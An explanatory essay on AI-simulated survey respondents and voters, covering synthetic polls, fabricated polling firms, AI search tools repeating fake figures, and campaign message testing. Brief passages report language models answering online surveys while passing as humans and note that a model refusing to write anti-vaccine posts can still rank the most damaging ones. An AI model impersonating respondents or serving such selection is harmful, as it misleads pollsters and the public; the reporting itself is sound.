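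These companies have published little evidence of their accuracy. The day before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but Trump won all four. Three days before the election, it gave Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning, while Silver Bulletin's forecast gave her 48.2 percent. In *Political Pollsters Are Trying to Save Money by Polling AI*, Al-Sibai quotes Fink's defence that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that the forecast was within the margin of error. The first point is fair, since neither result could refute a forecast so close to even, but the margin of sampling error does not apply to simulated people. If the agents' news included stories about polls, as campaign news usually does, the forecast depended partly on the polls that Aaru hoped to replace.

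A later report by Aaru and EY describes two cases in which a synthetic estimate came closer than a survey to a real-world benchmark. But the companies did not make either prediction in advance, and Silver Bulletin said the report read more like an advertisement. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which Electric Twin reproduced survey results more accurately than the method in a recent academic paper. This comparison is better evidence than the report, though Warner chose it.

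Warner's best argument is that failures in academic studies are weak evidence of what a company can achieve after investing heavily in a complex system. Research on elicitation partly supports this, since choices such as asking for percentages instead of single replies can change the error a great deal. Electric Twin's customer data may be a bigger advantage, because it describes the people the customer wants to understand. However, combining two companies' models barely improved Verasight's most elaborate synthetic poll.

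Synthetic samples are also easier to justify for commercial research than for political research. A company can use a rough ranking to narrow fifty product ideas down to five, because it can then test the five on real customers. Warner does not say that synthetic samples should replace polls, and compares the two to a saw and a hammer. Warner said other data would probably not predict a vote better than asking the voter, but thought Electric Twin's system could help pollsters model turnout.

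Nate Silver, Silver Bulletin's founder, argues that cheaper modelling makes original data more valuable. A model might make a reasonable estimate of what young Black men who voted for Trump think. But if their opinions shift, only a campaign that has reached some of them will notice, and its rivals won't have that information. Silver has a stake in this view because his forecasts depend on polls, but the argument holds even if simulations become much more accurate.

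### When a simulation becomes a poll in the news

In March 2026 the think tank Heartland Forward published its *Maternal Health Poll*, a two-page summary of opinion on deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth. It reports that 88 percent of Americans see these deaths as a serious problem and that 78.8 percent support more federal funding to prevent them. It refers throughout to "respondents". Only a note at the end explains that Aaru produced the figures by simulating thousands of individuals, and the note does not mention AI. It also states that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects. A simulation does avoid fatigue and interviewer effects, but almost every test of synthetic samples has found bias.

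Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without telling readers that the people were simulated. Weatherby and Recht describe in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* how anyone who followed the links could discover this. Axios later added an editor's note, quoted by Tangermann in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, that it had updated the story "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm". The note identifies the company, but readers would still have to work out that nobody had answered any questions.

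Even with a clear label, the simulation was poor evidence for the claim. It put trust in physicians at 52.6 percent and trust in nurses at 52.1 percent. Verasight's best synthetic poll missed by an average of 6.6 points, so with an error of that size, the true figures could be below half. The summary also reports a 22-point gap between Black and white "respondents" in extreme concern, but simulations often get the size of such gaps wrong.

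The most doubtful figure is the nearly 60 percent of respondents who, according to the summary, report that they or someone close to them has had complications during pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives to report on, so the figure is a guess about events in other people's lives. GPT-5.2 was once 30 points off on a question of this kind.

Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute mixed the two kinds of respondent, adding 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. Under the usual formula, increasing the sample from 373 to 487 lowers the margin of sampling error from 5.1 points to 4.4. The lower figure would be misleading, because the agents add no new human answers. They also make up 23 percent of the combined sample, so if their answers were 10 points too high, the topline would be 2.3 points too high. Even Warner told Silver Bulletin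 that this approach was not particularly defensible. It uses the human answers only to dilute the model's bias, while rectification uses them to measure and remove it.

### Rules about names and labels

Pollsters have responded mainly by defining what a poll is. AAPOR's code of ethics, dated June 2026, defines participants and respondents as human beings, as distinct from silicon responses, digital twins and other generated data (AAPOR, 2026). AAPOR's *Call for Comments* explains that "poll" and "survey" likewise refer to data from people, and that researchers must clearly identify synthetic data. Under these definitions, Heartland Forward could not have called its summary a poll. AAPOR reviews the code every five years. *Your Vote Matters* (AAPOR, 2026) reports that the executive council approved this revision unanimously before members voted on it.

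AAPOR also runs a programme in which pollsters promise to publish their methods. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires them to disclose how they collected the data, who conducted and paid for the research, and the exact wording of the questions. These items would help readers who look for them, but the label needs to be in the headline for people who see nothing else.

None of this bans synthetic respondents. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, lists three uses that an AAPOR task force identified in a 2026 report: testing a questionnaire before the survey, filling in missing answers afterwards, and producing synthetic data. The first is the least controversial. A simulated respondent can reveal that a question about a person's children also goes to people who said they have none, which is useful even if the simulated opinions are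 wrong.

Pew similarly distinguishes using AI to answer a survey from using it to help with one. Deane writes that Pew's researchers may use AI to write analysis code or sort people's written answers into categories, and that they will describe any meaningful use in the report's methodology. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs its own survey panel, states its position in the title of its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Like Pew, NORC depends on interviewing people.

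Market research has looser boundaries because its clients often want a prediction rather than a public record of opinion. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise its main international code, the ICC/ESOMAR code. The 2025 revision lists synthetic data among the changes that make it more important to establish who commissioned a project, who contributed and who is accountable. In *Code in Action*, written for the Insights Association, a US trade body, Courtright says its aim is to make the use of synthetic data deliberate and transparent, without slowing innovation or endorsing it uncritically.

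All of these are professional codes, and a start-up or think tank that has not signed up to one can ignore it. Poll aggregators have more direct power because they decide which polls go into their averages. FiftyPlusOne announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it would leave simulations out, citing the releases from Aaru and the Public Sentiment Institute. (Morris, who ran Verasight's tests of synthetic samples, also works on FiftyPlusOne.) Silver Bulletin also excludes estimates from multilevel regression and poststratification when their makers present them as polls. These estimates do not use language models, but Silver Bulletin objects to counting any model's output as new data.

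### Software that answers human surveys

Pollsters cannot label synthetic answers if they do not know that software produced them. In a 2025 article in the journal *PNAS*, Westwood showed that a language model could complete online surveys while passing as a person. AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certificates in AI, reports that models passed 99.8 percent of quality checks and that a few dozen fake interviews could flip important national estimates.

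Simple arithmetic shows why so few are enough. If software adds *k* answers for the trailing candidate to a poll of *n* people, the lead changes hands when

*k* > *n* × lead

If 510 people in a poll of 1,000 support one candidate and 490 support the other, adding 21 fake answers for the second candidate puts that candidate ahead. A 2-point lead is well within the margin of sampling error, so a careful reader would already call the race close, but headlines often name a leader. False answers that all favor one side also do not cancel out across polls the way sampling errors tend to.

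Fabricated answers can distort results for small groups more than results for the full sample. AAPOR's example of a statewide poll included 60 Hispanic adults. If six of them were software giving the same answer, the result for Hispanics could be off by up to 10 points, while the statewide figure would move by less than 1 point.

How often this happens is uncertain. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research and has an interest in showing that they are real. The researchers examined about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms and judged that chatbots had probably written fewer than 1 percent, though the figure was about 16 percent on one platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. At 1 percent, a poll with 1,000 responses would contain ten automated ones, which could reverse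 a lead of less than a point if they all favoured the same candidate. These figures are reassuring about most platforms, but the study may have missed the kind of convincing automated answers that Westwood argued are hard to recognise.

False answers can also come from people who rush through surveys for the reward. *'Our assumptions are broken'* (2026) describes a YouGov survey that appeared to show church attendance rising in England and Wales. The finding made headlines before it emerged that some of the data were fraudulent. YouGov accepted responsibility in March 2026 and promised to repeat the survey. The case does not by itself show how many of the false answers came from AI.

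Random recruitment offers some protection against fabricated answers. *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports Pew's view that opt-in surveys are increasingly vulnerable to AI-driven fraud and bogus respondents. Nobody can volunteer for a randomly recruited panel like Pew's, so a fraudster could not easily create hundreds of members, though a member could still let a chatbot answer. Replacing doubtful human answers with openly synthetic ones would not solve the problem, because every answer would then come from a model.

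### Wedgewood Polls

A pollster can invent results without using human or simulated respondents. In June 2026 an unknown firm called Wedgewood Polls released a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary, followed by polls of other closely watched races. The New York Times, Silver Bulletin, FiftyPlusOne and other aggregators included its figures. On October 20 the firm admitted that it had fabricated nearly all of them.

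The aggregators had made some checks on the firm. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that The New York Times asked Wedgewood who its pollsters were, how they sampled, contacted and weighted respondents, and who paid for the work, and that Wedgewood answered. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) write in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that FiftyPlusOne had also reviewed the firm's stated methods and confirmed that one of its two named pollsters had worked in the industry. A competent fabricator could still answer questions of this kind, because they only test whether a firm knows how polling works.

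FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood by examining individual answers. After a tip backed by evidence, it asked for the raw data from a poll of the Mississippi Senate race, which Radcliffe and colleagues received on October 15. The poll had appeared hours after a well-known forecaster rated the race slightly more competitive, and it showed the Republican ahead by only 4 points. Wedgewood said it had used Pollfish, a platform that finds survey-takers through apps and games, so FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews on the same race and compared the two files. In the genuine data, the interviews' identification numbers rose almost exactly in step with submission time, but Wedgewood's identification numbers did not follow the platform's patterns.

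The Wedgewood data also needed suspiciously little weighting. Pollsters measure the cost of weighting by the design effect:

effective sample size = number of interviews / design effect

Wedgewood's design effect was 1.18, compared with 2.4 for confirmed voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. A poll of 600 people would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 508 at the first value and 250 at the second. A low design effect doesn't prove anything by itself, since a very good sample also has one, but it is surprising in a cheap online poll.

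Wedgewood responded to these questions on social media, saying its polls were an "experimental project" to show how easily a fabricated firm could gain attention. It insisted that one poll, in Nebraska, was real. A data scientist at another aggregator had donated money toward the Nebraska poll to support a young firm.

The experiment may have affected a real campaign. In late June, a Wedgewood poll put Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, in single digits. McMorrow says that her fundraising then "dried up" and reporters began calling about a withdrawal. She withdrew before the primary. Her account does not prove that the poll ended her campaign, since no one can know how the campaign would have gone without it. But donors and reporters do respond to polls, and those following this race could not have known that the figure was invented.

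A smaller case had become public in August. PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (2026) reports that the firm Median Strategies posted at least three invented polls in three states. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared one as evidence of momentum a few days before the firm admitted the fraud. The firm, too, called its work a social experiment. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication and stressed that legitimate polls are based on responses from the public.

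Some pollsters doubt both firms' explanations. *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026), written by a pollster, reports unconfirmed suspicions that the firms wanted to move prices in prediction markets, where people bet on elections, and profit from the change.

Some pollsters invented data long before language models existed. Strength In Numbers' *A troubling trend of fake polls* (2026) reports that Research 2000 faked a daily tracker of President Obama's approval for more than a year, but adds that AI tools now make it trivial to fabricate toplines, crosstabs and the accompanying paperwork. Academic researchers are also at risk. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) describes a survey supplier whose chief operating officer and head of sales both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

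### How false results come back

By the time Wedgewood confessed, AI search tools had been repeating its figures for months. Between July 24 and October 20, *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) collected 151,872 answers from seven services to common questions about 63 competitive races. Wedgewood's figures appeared in 869 of those answers, covering 15 of the races.

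| Service | Answers with Wedgewood figures |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 258 |
| Claude | 147 |
| Perplexity | 79 |
| Google Search | 41 |
| Google AI Mode | 33 |
| Gemini | 13 |

This is about one answer in 175, so most users would not have seen the fake polls. But those who asked about an affected race had little chance of spotting them. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of the answers the group reviewed cast doubt on the firm. No answer cited Wedgewood's own website. The figures came mainly from aggregators' tables, including FiftyPlusOne's in 97 cases, so the services were repeating a mistake that experienced aggregators had already made.

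Synthetic polls could spread by the same route, with an additional danger. Suppose seven of the ten polls in an average come from people and three from a model that has learned from earlier coverage. While approval of the president stays at 50 percent, the model repeats 50 percent and looks perfectly accurate. If approval then falls to 40 percent and the model still gives 50, the average is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43

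The average therefore shows a fall of 7 points instead of 10. Anyone who judged pollsters by their distance from the average would also conclude that the human polls were now 3 points too low. The synthetic polls distort the average when opinion changes, which is when people most need polls.

False poll results can also change public opinion. If donors abandon a candidate because of an invented figure, the candidate can afford less advertising and may lose real support. An honest poll taken a month later would then seem to confirm the fake one. Weatherby and Recht warn that simulated polls could likewise influence public opinion instead of measuring it.

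The route through training data is harder to observe, because companies rarely disclose all of their training data. Heartland Forward's summary gives 88 percent as the share of Americans who see maternal deaths as a serious problem, and one explanatory note at the end might do little to change what a model trained on the summary learns from the figures. News stories that repeat the figures may omit the note. A later model asked to simulate Americans could then give an answer close to 88 percent, and a researcher who checked it against the published "poll" would mistake the agreement between two simulations for evidence about people.

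## Simulated voters in campaigns, message testing and persuasion

A campaign can use synthetic voters without publishing a single figure. Suppose it has ten possible advertisements about housing and enough money to run one. Its staff build a synthetic sample of undecided voters and ask how likely each one is to support the candidate. They then repeat the question with each advertisement in the prompt, and rank the advertisements by

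estimated effect = average support with the advertisement − average support without it

The winner goes to real people, either in a further test or directly on television.

This workflow depends on predicting how opinions change, not just what they are now. A sample that matches every current poll can still rank the advertisements wrongly. Republicans have written a great deal about immigration, but few texts record what the same Republican thought before and after hearing a particular argument, so models have probably had less evidence about how opinions change.

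The alternative is expensive, because most messages move opinion only a little. If about half of voters support the candidate, a campaign that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two advertisements has to show each of them to about

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a difference of one percentage point, that is about 39,000 people per advertisement. A synthetic ranking can therefore be useful without being very good. Suppose the true effects of the ten advertisements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Choosing the top-ranked one then gains about 1.5 × *r* points on average over choosing at random, where *r* is the correlation between estimated and true effects. If *r* is 0.5, the gain is about 0.8 points.

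### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can predict such effects. The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. The team had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate people who had seen each version of the material, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

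GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experimental results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on nearly the same experiments, reports a correlation of 0.85. Correlations also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization alone cannot explain them.

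But GPT-4 overestimated the effects by about a factor of two, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. Doubling every effect doesn't change their ranking, but it misleads anyone setting a budget. If a $100,000 advertisement is predicted to win 4,000 votes, each vote appears to cost $25. If it actually wins 2,000, each costs $50, and the campaign might do better to spend the money on knocking on doors. GPT-4 may exaggerate the effects because a synthetic respondent processes every word of the material, while real participants skim.

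A correlation across 70 experiments also overstates how useful the method is to a campaign. Some subjects are easier to change minds about than others, and a model can achieve a high correlation by recognising which. A campaign compares messages on the same subject, where the differences are smaller. A closer test is a megastudy, in which researchers compare the effects of many messages or other interventions on the same outcome. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

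GPT-4's predictions of how people would respond to messages were broadly accurate across demographic groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In contrast, when models predict current opinion, they tend to be least accurate for Republicans. A model can apparently misjudge Republicans' current opinions and still predict which message will persuade them.

How well models predict other experiments depends on the model and the subject. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had models forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. Further training can also improve predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning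 LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small Qwen model on individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, its predictions were 26 percent closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the same model before this training, and 13 percent closer than GPT-4o's.

Campaigns ultimately care about what people do, which survey experiments seldom measure. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78 percent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 experiments on real-world behaviour from the economics literature. The predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political messages.

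### Simulated deliberation

Deliberation exposes people to several sides of an issue, and its effects may be harder to guess than those of an advertisement, which makes one side's case. In 2019 the America in One Room project brought together 526 randomly recruited registered voters to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, and asked them the same questions before and after. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models, all from 2025 or earlier, personas with 13 of each participant's traits, including party. They then asked the models 72 of the questions, first without and then with balanced briefing material in the prompt.

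Respondents used a 0 to 10 scale to rate five statements about the other party, such as that its supporters don't know enough. The table shows the average change in these ratings, where a negative figure means less hostility. As a check, Wali and Tayyab also gave two of the models encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefing.

| Respondents | After political briefing | After irrelevant articles |
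|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | |

GPT-5.1's synthetic citizens became more hostile, while real citizens became less hostile. Those simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as real citizens, and those simulated by DeepSeek hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models follow a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing.

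The paper pays too little attention to its irrelevant articles. Reading about the history of pasta softened simulated partisans' views of the other party more than three times as much as real deliberation softened those of real partisans. Some of the change therefore comes from putting any text at all before the question. Measured against the irrelevant articles, Gemini's shift shrinks from −1.36 to −0.61, about three times the human shift, while GPT-5.1's grows to +1.25. A campaign should likewise compare each advertisement with a neutral text of similar length, not with an empty prompt.

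The human figure is also an imperfect benchmark, because the participants talked in moderated small groups and questioned competing experts, while the models only read the briefing. Nobody knows how far the briefing alone would have moved people, so DeepSeek's result might be right for people who only read it. The wording may also have mattered, since the original statements referred to "those people", which was clear in the human survey but less clear in an isolated prompt. When Wali and Tayyab named the party and left out independents, Gemini's change was −0.34, close to the human one. GPT-5.1 still moved the wrong way, by 0.24, so its error is the better established of the two.

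GPT-5.1 did better on policy, moving in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions, compared with four of the five about the other party. Showing the synthetic citizens each other's replies, as a rough substitute for discussion, cut those four reversals to one. But it made Gemini worse, raising its shift from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift.

These failures are compatible with GPT-4's success with survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues measured how well the model ranked hundreds of effects, so it could score well even if it predicted every effect to be twice its actual size. Wali and Tayyab measured the size and direction of one average change, mostly on a single sensitive subject.

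### Simulated focus groups

Parties also use focus groups, moderated discussions among about six to ten people, to learn why a message works. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when simulated participants may replace real ones. The rules depend mainly on the purpose of the research. A party that wants to learn how voters form and defend their opinions in conversation needs real people, however low the stakes, because simulated participants drift out of their roles, agree too readily and lose minority views. In an interview with Karpas (2026) for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli stressed that models reproduce average behaviour well but not outliers, who often sway everyone else in politics.

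Novelli and colleagues allow simulation when a party only wants to compare options it already has, such as three slogans, but they require more human evidence as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

| Stakes | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal exploration | Making a rough shortlist | Personas written from a prompt or built from voter data |
| Limited and reversible | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Personas built from voter data, with a quick check against people where possible |
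| High | Paid advertising, targeting | Personas corrected with human answers, then tests on real people before launch |

They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages for swing voters. In the simulation, message A ranks first and C generates little interest. In three live groups, however, B gets the strongest emotional response, and participants doubt A's credibility for reasons that did not come up in the simulation. The party chooses B and uses simulated groups to look for weaknesses an opponent could attack. It then rewrites the part about cost and tests the new version on another live group.

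The campaign is invented, so it shows how the rules would work but not that they produce better decisions. Three live groups also contain at most about 30 people. That can be enough to reveal that a message confuses or offends, but it is too few to show which of two decent messages would win an extra point of support. To find that out, a party still has to run a large experiment.

The research firm Ipsos, which has a commercial interest in such tools, tried something similar during the 2024 British election. It built five AI personas of undecided voters in closely fought constituencies and fed them campaign material. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that statements by local candidates led four of the five to prefer a party they had not preferred before, while news summaries of the debates had little effect. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports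 that three of the five "voted" for their constituency's winner, supposedly a sign that they mirrored real voting patterns. But if each seat was a toss-up between two parties, random guessing would do at least that well half the time. The personas also had to read every candidate's statement, while many voters read none. Ipsos warns that its personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and recommends them mainly for early creative work.

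Campaign professionals have raised doubts too. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, describes a hypothetical manager who asks a model the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think. The answer lists the arguments that worked and the groups that moved, but no voter was asked. Porter worries less about absurd answers, which a manager would reject, than about reasonable ones that gradually replace evidence.

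Novelli and colleagues also warn that simulations are so cheap that a party faction could keep commissioning them until one supports its position. They add that staff who stop running live groups may lose the skill of telling polite agreement from enthusiasm, and cannot relearn it in the middle of a crisis. They acknowledge that a party with no tradition of running such groups might still gain from a cheap simulation. The loss of skill is a prediction, drawn partly from older research on automation, and they offer no measurements of it in parties.

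### When a model speaks as a partisan to real people

In all these uses, the synthetic partisan answers a researcher or strategist. Accuracy matters differently when a synthetic partisan talks to ordinary voters, because one that is too inaccurate for polling can still teach them something.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 Democrats and Republicans talk about the environment for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which answered as a typical member of the other party. Before and after the conversation, participants guessed, on a scale from 1 to 5, how the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products.

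Both bots were more extreme than the partisans they simulated. The Republican bot scored 3.08, compared with an average of 3.73 among real Republicans, and the Democratic bot scored 4.58, compared with 4.15 among real Democrats. But Democrats' initial guesses about Republicans were even less accurate than the bot. They wrongly thought the average Republican opposed green products, and their guesses were off by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for the bot. Moving toward the bot's score therefore brought them closer to the truth. Overall, guesses became 0.39 points more accurate, and warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point feeling thermometer.

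Republicans' guesses also became slightly more accurate, although their average guess had started closer to the truth than the Democratic bot's answer. This may be because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If one Republican guesses 3 and another guesses 5, their average is close to the real 4.15, but each would become more accurate by moving to the bot's 4.58.

Later experiments in the series added control groups. Democrats who had talked to a Republican bot rated Republicans at 29 degrees, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. Given a choice between talking to a real member of the other party and contemplating their own death for three minutes, 67 percent of participants who had chatted about immigration chose to talk, compared with 61 percent of the control group. But in the last experiment, the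 gain in warmth had shrunk a week later from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Combining two experiments left a small effect of 0.12.

A bot can also reduce partisan hostility by not behaving as people expect of its party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American partisans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1, which posed as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. The main measure was the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other, which averaged 47.5 points at the start. Compared with an agreeing bot from their own party, an agreeing bot from the other party narrowed that gap by 5.3 points. A disagreeing bot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1, though mainly by making people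 cooler toward their own side.

Participants did not change their own positions on the issue, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later. People who had talked to a simulated opponent who agreed with them also saw the other party as 11 points closer to their own view. But if most members of that party disagree with them, the bot improves relations while giving people a false impression of the other side.

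### Targeting, harmful messages and invented supporters

A campaign may want to predict which message works best for each group of voters, which is harder than predicting which works best overall because the model has to get differences between effects right. When a message works on young voters but fails on old ones, for example, there is an interaction between message and age. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, an earlier version of the comparison by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. Synthetic samples also tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as Smith found at Pew, so a campaign that relies on them may tailor its messages more than real voters' responses would justify.

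Even correct tailoring seems to add little. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Adapting a conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point of persuasion on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to fill its replies with information, had a larger effect, but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. Salvi and colleagues reported a more alarming result the same year, from debates between 900 Americans and either GPT-4 or a human. GPT-4 clearly beat human debaters only when it knew facts such as the opponent's age and party. However, their main comparison was between the model and people, so it is weaker evidence of how much the personal facts improved the model's performance.

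Harmful messages are a more immediate concern than precise targeting. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such a post may still help someone choose the most damaging one from a list. Safeguards that only stop a model from writing harmful posts would not prevent this.

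Novelli and colleagues want parties to rule out three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, testing messages meant to keep people from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated groups. They infer these dangers from what the technology can do, not from documented campaigns, and concede that the bans would need some means of enforcement. The first ban is much broader than the other two because it would cover honest attacks on a rival's record, which are a normal part of elections. Parties have also long studied the voters they hope to win over.

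AI-generated voters can also be presented to the public as real people. Before the British elections of 7 May 2026, a video on Facebook appeared to show a presenter asking passers-by how they would vote. All of them said Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, except one who named Restore. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that AI had generated the whole scene, including the people. Written imitations can also be convincing. 404 Media describes an experiment in which 948 people in Britain compared real answers from the television debate programme *Question Time* with a model's imitations of the same speakers, and judged the imitations more authentic.

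Neither case shows that anyone changed their vote. The fear is that people will take such displays as a sign of what others like them believe. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas about a related worry. If politicians learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it in speeches, voters will hear an artificial opinion described as their own.
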